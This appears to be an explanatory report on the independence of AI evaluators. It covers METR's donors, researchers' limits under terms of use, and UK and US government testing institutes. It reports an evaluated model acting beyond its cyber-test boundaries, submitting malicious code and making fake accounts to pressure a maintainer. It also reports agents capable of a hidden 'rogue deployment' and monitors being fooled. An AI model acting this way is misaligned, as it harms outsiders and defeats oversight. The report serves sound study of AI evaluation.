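METR names many of its supporters but not how much each one gave. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, whose endowments are much older than any AI laboratory. It also includes the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and some individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. METR can therefore reasonably claim that its funding is diverse, but readers can't tell whether the donors with Anthropic connections supply 5% of its income or 50%.

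The $10 million METR received from RAND, a policy research organisation, is the best documented indirect link. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. The $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in the six months to August 2026. METR could probably survive losing a grant of that size, though not comfortably.

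METR now refuses all gifts from people who work at laboratories. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR's *FYI*, it was open to money from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The looser rule was tempting because, as the appeal explains, METR competes with the laboratories for researchers, and researchers' rising pay made fundraising a limit on how fast it could hire. An AI boom therefore makes evaluation more expensive while making some of the donors richer.

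The new rule applies to employees but not shareholders, so an investor who has never worked at a laboratory can still give. It may also fail to cover some donations from employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list their shares, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the money. If an Anthropic engineer gave to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, and the fund then supported METR, the rule might not apply.

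Coefficient has been looking for more donors too, and other billionaires committed more than $200 million to its initiatives in 2025. But donors who all made their money at Anthropic would not diversify its funding much, because their wealth would rise and fall together. Evaluators have seen a donor's wealth vanish before, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and grant recipients faced demands to return money from its Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. If so, evaluators would keep the money they had already received, but they could still lose future grants.

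### Do donors direct the findings?

Critics often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The most serious is that donors tell evaluators what to find, or that evaluators guess which findings donors want and report those. No critic has documented an instruction from a donor, a changed conclusion or a grant withdrawn after an unwelcome result.

METR's published findings don't simply follow donors' interests either. In a randomised trial (METR, 2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer to work on their own projects with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That result would not have suited an investor hoping for higher AI share prices or a donor who wanted alarming evidence about AI speeding up research.

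METR's update to its donors, *Progress Report* (2026), also contained mixed findings. METR reported that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. Mixed findings are only moderate evidence of independence, since nobody outside METR knows which projects it dropped or never proposed.

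### Do evaluators share their donors' outlook?

The evidence for a shared outlook is much stronger. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of Coefficient's team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and says these ties provide useful knowledge but also create conflicts. According to Gyges, several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

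Donors can affect research without giving orders. Those who fear losing control of AI will fund people who want to study that risk, and those people will choose their questions accordingly. They may investigate rogue agents thoroughly and pay less attention to, say, discrimination or fraud. If they also share assumptions about what good evidence looks like, they could make the same mistakes. The AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members would then provide a weaker check than twelve independent evaluators, as with auditors who share an AI model. Nobody has measured how often the members' mistakes coincide.

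A shared outlook doesn't prove bias, though. People who study a danger usually believe it might be real, and they may have been right before any donor agreed with them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that former laboratory staff are well suited to judging what models can do. That is a good reason to hire former staff, but some evaluators still need to come from elsewhere.

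### Is distrust reasonable?

An outsider can reasonably distrust an evaluator without showing that anyone influenced it. Under METR's own conflict policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff are to imagine publishing the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment much less.

METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment, while Bak-Coleman applies it to the whole network of donors and former colleagues. Under that broader reading, a donor giving away their shares or a former employee selling them matters little, because the public still sees the same people and money on both sides. That seems right as a point about legitimacy. However, Bak-Coleman's evidence is a chart of connections, which shows why someone might distrust the Forum's members but not how many people do or how much.

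Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies. Critics had singled out METR because one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing weakens the charge of direct influence, but the investigator could still have known that the appointment was coming.

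Some doubters are executives with interests of their own, who may prefer a weaker evaluator to one with better-hidden ties. The alternatives discussed were not obviously more independent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would make direct competitors the evaluators.

METR could reduce some of the distrust fairly easily by publishing how much each large donor gave and asking those donors to disclose their shares in AI companies. Refusing every donor with a stake in AI would exclude almost everyone, because an ordinary portfolio of American shares now includes Alphabet and Microsoft. If amounts and holdings were public, readers could at least tell a foundation with 2% of its assets in an AI company from one with half.

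### A stake can favour alarm

Most of this criticism assumes that a donor with Anthropic shares would want evaluators to judge Anthropic leniently. Bass argues that the shares also help fund alarm about AI, because growth in Anthropic's value gives the same donors more to spend on evaluators and on journalism about AI risk. In Bass's view, this alarm makes Anthropic's models look more powerful and makes the regulation that the evaluators want more likely. Bass calls this arrangement being "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong as a description of METR's funding. Bass offers no evidence that the arrangement has changed any finding.

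Besides Bass's version, *The AI Eval Political Economy* offers another account of how alarm can help a laboratory. It argues that developers have used somewhat scary test results to their advantage by choosing who tests their models and which results to feature in system cards. A model that can find security flaws, for example, sounds both dangerous and worth buying. The essay warns that evaluations will lose support as a basis for policy if people come to see them as part of the companies' publicity, but it doesn't blame the evaluators alone.

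So the direction of any bias should depend on the type of finding. A shareholder gains if people believe that Anthropic's models are extremely capable, and loses if they believe that Anthropic can't control them. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This was alarming, but it was probably also welcome to investors, because the company was preparing to sell shares. However, METR had also told its donors that one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic, had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. That finding is hard to explain by a bias in favour of shareholders.

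If both frightening and reassuring results can be attributed to the donors' shares, no result can count against the theory. A better test would be whether evaluators whose donors own part of Anthropic judge it more gently than they judge OpenAI or Google on the same question. METR's four-company pilot might have allowed this test, but METR avoided inviting comparisons.

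## Researchers who have only public access and its terms of use

Many academics and independent researchers test AI models through an ordinary account. They have no contract with the laboratory, so it doesn't pay them and can't edit or veto what they write. But they must accept its terms of use to open the account, and the largest laboratories' terms forbid some things a safety test may require.

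### What the terms forbid

To find out how well a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to get past them, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model break its rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already banned unsolicited testing. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, and elsewhere in the policy it allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within certain limits. The policy presumably allows a mathematics benchmark and prohibits an attempt to extract instructions for making a pathogen, but much safety research falls between the two.

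Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (current version effective 12 November, according to ConductAtlas) prohibits jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar ban but allows Google to make exceptions for scientific or educational work.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Getting past safeguards** | Forbidden | Forbidden without prior authorisation | Forbidden |
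| **Who can get an exception** | Specific partners, case by case | Anyone Anthropic authorises | Scientific and educational uses, at Google's discretion |
| **Possible penalty** | Loss of access | Warning, slower service, suspension or closure, on suspicion alone | Limits on AI products or the whole Google account, after repeated violations |

Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without permission. Read literally, this rule would cover a small lie detector trained on Claude's answers, although Anthropic's examples are about copying the model. OpenAI's equivalent rule covers only models meant as alternatives to its own, so it would probably allow the same detector.

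### Suspensions and legal threats

Laboratories look for violations partly with automated systems, which can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. Google's systems and reviewers look for attempts to get around safety protections, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. An academic whose email and files are in the same Google account could lose access to those as well as to the chatbot. Google and OpenAI both let users appeal.

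Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that legal uncertainty and technical barriers had hindered their own research. Several of them wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws.

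Terms of use can themselves contain legal threats. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told users who knowingly infringe copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You", according to *Top AI researchers ask OpenAI, Meta and more to allow independent research*. A researcher testing whether the generator copies films would have to use it to try to make such copies.

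A researcher can also lose access by accident. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that in August 2026 five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access to OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, and that OpenAI blamed a technical error. OpenAI apologised on a help page, writing, "This was our error," but not everyone regained access. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that they had been approved for more than a month before the error. OpenAI then asked them to verify again, found them ineligible and said its support staff could not change the result.

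Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have lost accounts because of safety testing. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many belonged to researchers, or how many of those were testing in good faith. Even a low count would not be very reassuring, because it would leave out researchers who avoid risky tests for fear of a ban.

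### What access programmes offer and demand

Safeguards also obstruct people who use models for legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it has vetted.

Applicants to the underlying programme must describe their planned defensive work and supply information that helps OpenAI judge whether to trust them, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Approval isn't automatic, and members must stay within the approved scope. When OpenAI launched the programme, it said that its usage policies would still apply to them. OpenAI's biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements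 with the company, which excludes most independent researchers. Anthropic also has verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences.

These programmes are useful to people who want a model's help to find software flaws or study proteins, but they aren't designed for researchers who want to find and publish problems with the model itself.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty comes closer to that. It pays outsiders for reports of certain faults, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). That attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. A researcher who finds a way into other users' accounts has a clearer route than one who finds that the model will explain how to make a poison, because OpenAI runs a separate bounty for conventional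 security vulnerabilities and its security page invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report them.

### Models that disappear or change

Public access to a model can depend on a government's permission as well as the company's. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anyone testing them had to stop. Two weeks later, Fable was still unavailable and OpenAI was restricting its own new model at the administration's request, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

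An unannounced change to a model can damage a study more than a shutdown, because the researcher may unknowingly publish a wrong result. Anthropic originally planned to secretly limit how much Fable 5 would help people develop rival AI models, but made the limits visible after researchers objected, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Under the original plan, an outsider measuring how well Fable could do AI research might have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it. METR was working on a closely related question at Anthropic that year, with internal data that could have revealed the problem.

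Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that a company could also have a commercial reason to offer one version of a model for testing and another for sale. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that researchers would know the model had changed without learning how. Researchers would still have to trust the company to change the identifier when the model changes.

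Researchers with only public access to OpenAI's models also can't check the models' reasoning for signs that they recognised a test. OpenAI hides this reasoning from ordinary users and prohibits them from circumventing safeguards to extract it, but has given some invited testers direct access to the chain of thought.

Public access also costs money, and its limits make some measurements more expensive. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 30% of the time, a researcher needs about 900 repeated queries to estimate that rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. One query can be enough if the company shows the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The saving is smaller for models that reason before answering, since their reasoning varies between attempts. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because rivals can use them to work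 out details of a model's design.

Free usage would lower these researchers' costs, but like other in-kind support it creates some financial dependence. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI offered $10 million in free usage for cyber defence work.

### Tests that the company can read

Anyone who tests a model through a public interface has to send the test to the company. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini interface for developers for 55 days to look for misuse, and its staff may read the ones its filters flag. Such filters should flag questions about dangerous abilities. Keeping prompts to check for misuse differs from training on them, but outsiders can't verify what happens to the prompts.

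Bucknall and colleagues call the general difficulty a mutual privacy problem. Write P for what each side wants to keep private and R for what it needs from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. The problem arises when both of these sets contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

The evaluator needs to know which version of the model it is testing, but the company may want to keep that secret. The company needs the test questions to run the model on them, and the evaluator would rather not share them.

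An evaluator's independence depends partly on privacy, because a company that has seen a test can change the result without pressuring the evaluator. It could train the model on the questions, or strengthen the safeguards against only those prompts. The next test would then show an improvement that ordinary users don't get, and an honest evaluator would report it. FrontierMath raised the same worry when OpenAI had most of the answers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the organisers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one because they were also concerned about exposing questions. Evaluators may also want to hide their scoring methods, since a developer who knows how a test is scored can aim for the score.

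Ordinary users have few ways to keep their tests private from the company. OpenAI has offered zero data retention to invited testers who needed it, so an evaluator may need the company's permission to get this privacy. An evaluator could instead use an anonymous account to look like any other customer. This would have an advantage similar to that of Gujarat's back-checks, which worked partly because nobody warned the plants. But Anthropic prohibits creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. Access programmes provide a more useful model but require applicants to identify themselves, so researchers who join can no longer expect to be treated like other customers.

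### When more data can replace deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access "is insufficient for rigorous AI audits". In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. A 2025 exercise provided some direct evidence for this view. A team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team with only the kind of access the public gets did not.

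A November 2026 paper suggests that the answer depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-off as follows:

1. Choose something to detect, in models where the researchers already know the right answer.
2. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job.
3. Repeat this with different levels of access to the model, numbers of queries and sizes of probe, and keep the best score for each combination.
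4. Draw lines joining the combinations that score equally well. If a combination with little access and a lot of data is on the same line as one with more access and less data, data can replace access.

One of their tasks was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. With deeper access, it also received the internal activity of the model's hidden layers as the model produced the reply.

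The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages were roughly these:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| **No hidden layers** | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| **One hidden layer** | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data closed most of the gap for an auditor without access to hidden layers, but it still did slightly worse than an auditor with access to one layer and 100 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. At least for this task, a company willing to help could therefore provide most of the benefit by sharing one layer, without handing over its weights. On Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

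More data made up for limited access more fully when the task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an outsider can estimate it well with enough queries. More queries generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

In a third task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the model's hidden layers helped because they are harder to fake consistently. The test used very small models, but the result is discouraging for anyone trying to catch a company substituting answers through a public interface.

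So the 2024 claim does not hold for every audit, but it still looks right for some of the most worrying ones. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, which might reveal more than hidden layers do. Other methods might also do better than their probes with the same resources.

Deeper access can also give an auditor false confidence. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and adding data usually lowered the score on other kinds slightly. A researcher with only public access who finds a new kind of lie could be more useful than an insider with an excellent detector for a known kind.

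Goyal and colleagues want auditing rules to specify access, data and computing together for each purpose. They cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of how little an outside investigator may get. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

### Open-weight models

Goyal and colleagues could look inside the four language models because their developers publish the weights. A researcher who has downloaded a model can run it privately, remove its safeguards and inspect its internals. The researcher no longer depends on the developer for access to that model, because the developer can't close an account, read the tests or change the version halfway through. The researcher still needs computing power, which is expensive for the largest models, but can buy it from many suppliers.

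Access dependence remains for every closed model. A laboratory's strongest model may have abilities that no open model has, and its safety also depends on filters and monitoring that no one can download. Even among the four open models, the probe's score ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma when it could read only the text of the replies. With that much variation, a researcher can't assume that the results will hold for a closed model.

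Open models are useful for developing a test before running it on a closed model, and they can help put a finding in context. During the dispute over Fable, the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press. But that comparison still required someone to test Fable.

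### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two protections for good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that the protection should hold even when the research exposes the company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm.

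Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account bans. A company that has promised only not to sue can still ban researchers who embarrass it. Facebook banned the Ad Observatory team. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting both protections. The Federation of American Scientists published a memo proposing that the US government back them.

The companies' main concern is misuse, because a jailbreak for research looks much like a jailbreak for an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had cut off researchers over possible work on biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. It didn't know whether they were doing such work, but they had got around its geographic restrictions and obscured their purpose. An evaluator might also hide the purpose of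 a test to keep it private, so any AI company would find it hard to accept a safe harbour that protected concealment.

Well-intentioned tests can also be unsafe. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted outside the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two of its outside partners. Some such tests use models with lowered safeguards that aren't available to the public, so the incidents support containment rules more than a ban on public research.

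Somebody also has to decide which researchers are acting in good faith. If the company decides, researchers again need its permission. A university or another independent body could vet them instead, but the company would then have to trust that body's judgment about who should be allowed to attack the model.

The companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI changed its terms to protect academic safety research after seeing an early draft, though some ambiguity remained, according to the proposal. OpenAI later banned unsolicited safety testing, which did not clarify what researchers may do. In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. The current usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic still contain no general safe harbour for safety research.

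In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other organisations can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that it covers safety and other unexpected behaviour as well as security flaws. This fills a gap in official policy, because the US Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers under the main hacking law applied to security research. But the framework is voluntary, so it protects researchers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

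## Government institutes, with public money and negotiated access

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so the institutes don't need money from the AI companies whose models they test, and they can ask for much more access than the public gets. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so both have tested models mostly by agreement. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

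### Two institutes and their budgets

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce with an initial £100 million. That November, at the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. AISI has since reported funding of about £66 million a year. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament from the UK's AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

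The American institute started at about the same time inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024.

Neither institute depends financially on the companies it tests, because a company that disliked a report could not cut the institute's budget. Both institutes can still lose access, however, and both depend on politicians for money and instructions.

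### What the agreements allow

The American institute, now called CAISI, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes the newer agreements as covering tests before and after release and some joint research. Companies may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so CAISI can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which most private evaluators cannot do.

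Outsiders know less about who decides what the institutes publish, because most of the full agreements are not public. When AISI published results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colour, but in August 2026 it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and described in detail what the model had done wrong.

The US government has been more secretive. In August 2026 it finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but an official would not immediately say how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*,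 2026).

Governments also have their own reasons to withhold results, so the public wouldn't see everything even if companies gave up every right to edit. Canada's institute, for example, argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold test questions about weapons and details of successful jailbreaks, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

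### From shallow access to deep

At Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. But in early 2024, AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case of a laboratory giving an outside evaluator pre-release access, in which Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that apparently included AISI. The models still had their safety training and the testers could not fine-tune them, so a failure to elicit dangerous behaviour was weak evidence of safety.

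A committee of MPs also raised concerns that year about reports that AISI could not get some companies' models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

Access then improved. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version that autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December. By 2026 AISI was testing Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

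| Period | Models | Access for government testers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Early but shallow, apparently including AISI |
| Late 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | Early, for the UK and US institutes together |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | Deep, with cyber safeguards disabled |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld from AISI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | White House asked the companies to let US testers go first |

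The Mythos 5 tests show what deep access can reveal and how it can go wrong. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

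AISI published an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October it published a further analysis of why the model had misbehaved, and Anthropic published its own the same day. The reports embarrassed both organisations, which is some evidence that AISI will criticise a company it relies on, though not the strongest, because AISI's own test had affected strangers and it could hardly have concealed that. The incident also gives laboratories a fair reason to ask, before they remove a model's safeguards for an institute, how securely the institute will run it.

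### The autumn 2026 interruption

Five weeks after the incident report, news broke that Anthropic had not given AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would now review frontier models.

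The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days earlier, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

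Despite its timing, Anthropic's refusal does not appear to have been punishment of AISI for the August report. The White House made the same request to OpenAI, and Anthropic said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of American organisations could use it. METR, an American evaluator, got to test the same model even though it had repeatedly criticised Anthropic.

AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1, like Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, apparently had nothing to do with anyone's findings. Because AISI could not have kept access by softening a report, the loss was less corrupting than retaliation would have been, but it left AISI just as unable to test the model.

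The White House dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's story. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September at the latest, so AISI's access to new models was in doubt for at least a month.

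Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the reversal, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In 2024 the two governments' institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, which AISI called a landmark. Two years later, the White House still asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

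### New names and new instructions

Ministers have changed both institutes' priorities. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, listed a wide range of dangers, including the concentration of "unaccountable power" and the use of AI to undermine trust in society. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

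Pressure to sound more positive about AI had begun much earlier. Soon after the institute opened, a government witness told a House of Lords committee that they wished they could talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". The committee's chair remarked on the taskforce's "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. CAISI's new instructions included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, so it has to defend American companies' interests abroad while also testing their models. It has since renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according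 to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Outsiders don't have the texts of the agreements, so they can't tell what changed.

A government institute can change its name or priorities without losing independence. Elected governments are entitled to decide how to spend public money, and a narrower institute may do better work on the risks it still covers. But if it can test a model only for the dangers ministers care about, its scope is limited, just as it would be if a company had refused to provide data. Readers may find this limit harder to notice, because the institute never asks about the other dangers.

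### Testing the companies a government wants to attract

The UK government wants AI companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services, and it has sometimes negotiated such deals alongside safety testing. In February 2025, it announced AISI's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A later agreement with Google DeepMind covered an automated materials laboratory in the UK, priority access to scientific models for British researchers, and a possible version of Gemini for government, according to Particle News' *UK and Google DeepMind Sign AI Pact Pledging 2026 Automated Lab*. The agreement also expanded AISI's research partnership with the company, including shared access to proprietary models and data.

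Deals like these give a minister something to lose if AISI offends the company. They may also help AISI, because a company that wants government contracts has more reason to cooperate with government testers. There is no public evidence that a minister has asked AISI to soften a finding for commercial reasons. AISI published its critical report on Mythos 5 about 18 months after the partnership with Anthropic.

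The effect on legislation is better documented. The government once told MPs it would consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By August 2026 Narayan was defending voluntary testing, although he did not rule out a law (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the UK's approach. The committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

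In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. He warned that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Access dependence therefore affects the government as well as its testers. Ministers could give AISI a legal right to see models, but they fear that the whole country would lose access to those models if the power were used. Their fear has some basis, since most frontier models come from the United States and China, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. But if the government won't legislate until that risk has gone, AISI will probably depend on the companies' goodwill indefinitely.

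The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Companies might be less open with an institute that could punish them for what it learned. This is a good argument against letting AISI fine companies, but a much weaker one against giving it a right to see their models, because a separate regulator could enforce that right.

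Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more for Britain's evaluation industry, for example by helping firms become trusted providers and setting requirements for critical uses. They acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. It could also create another conflict of interest, because AISI would be helping to build an industry whose standards it helped to set.

### What the European Commission can demand

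The EU's AI Act doesn't rely on agreements with the companies. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Like the EU's law on platform data, it replaces the company's permission with a regulator's decision. The Commission's AI Office can use it in stages:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a company to supply documents and other information about a model.
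2. If those aren't enough to show whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
3. For the evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to give its reasons and a deadline.
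4. If it finds a problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

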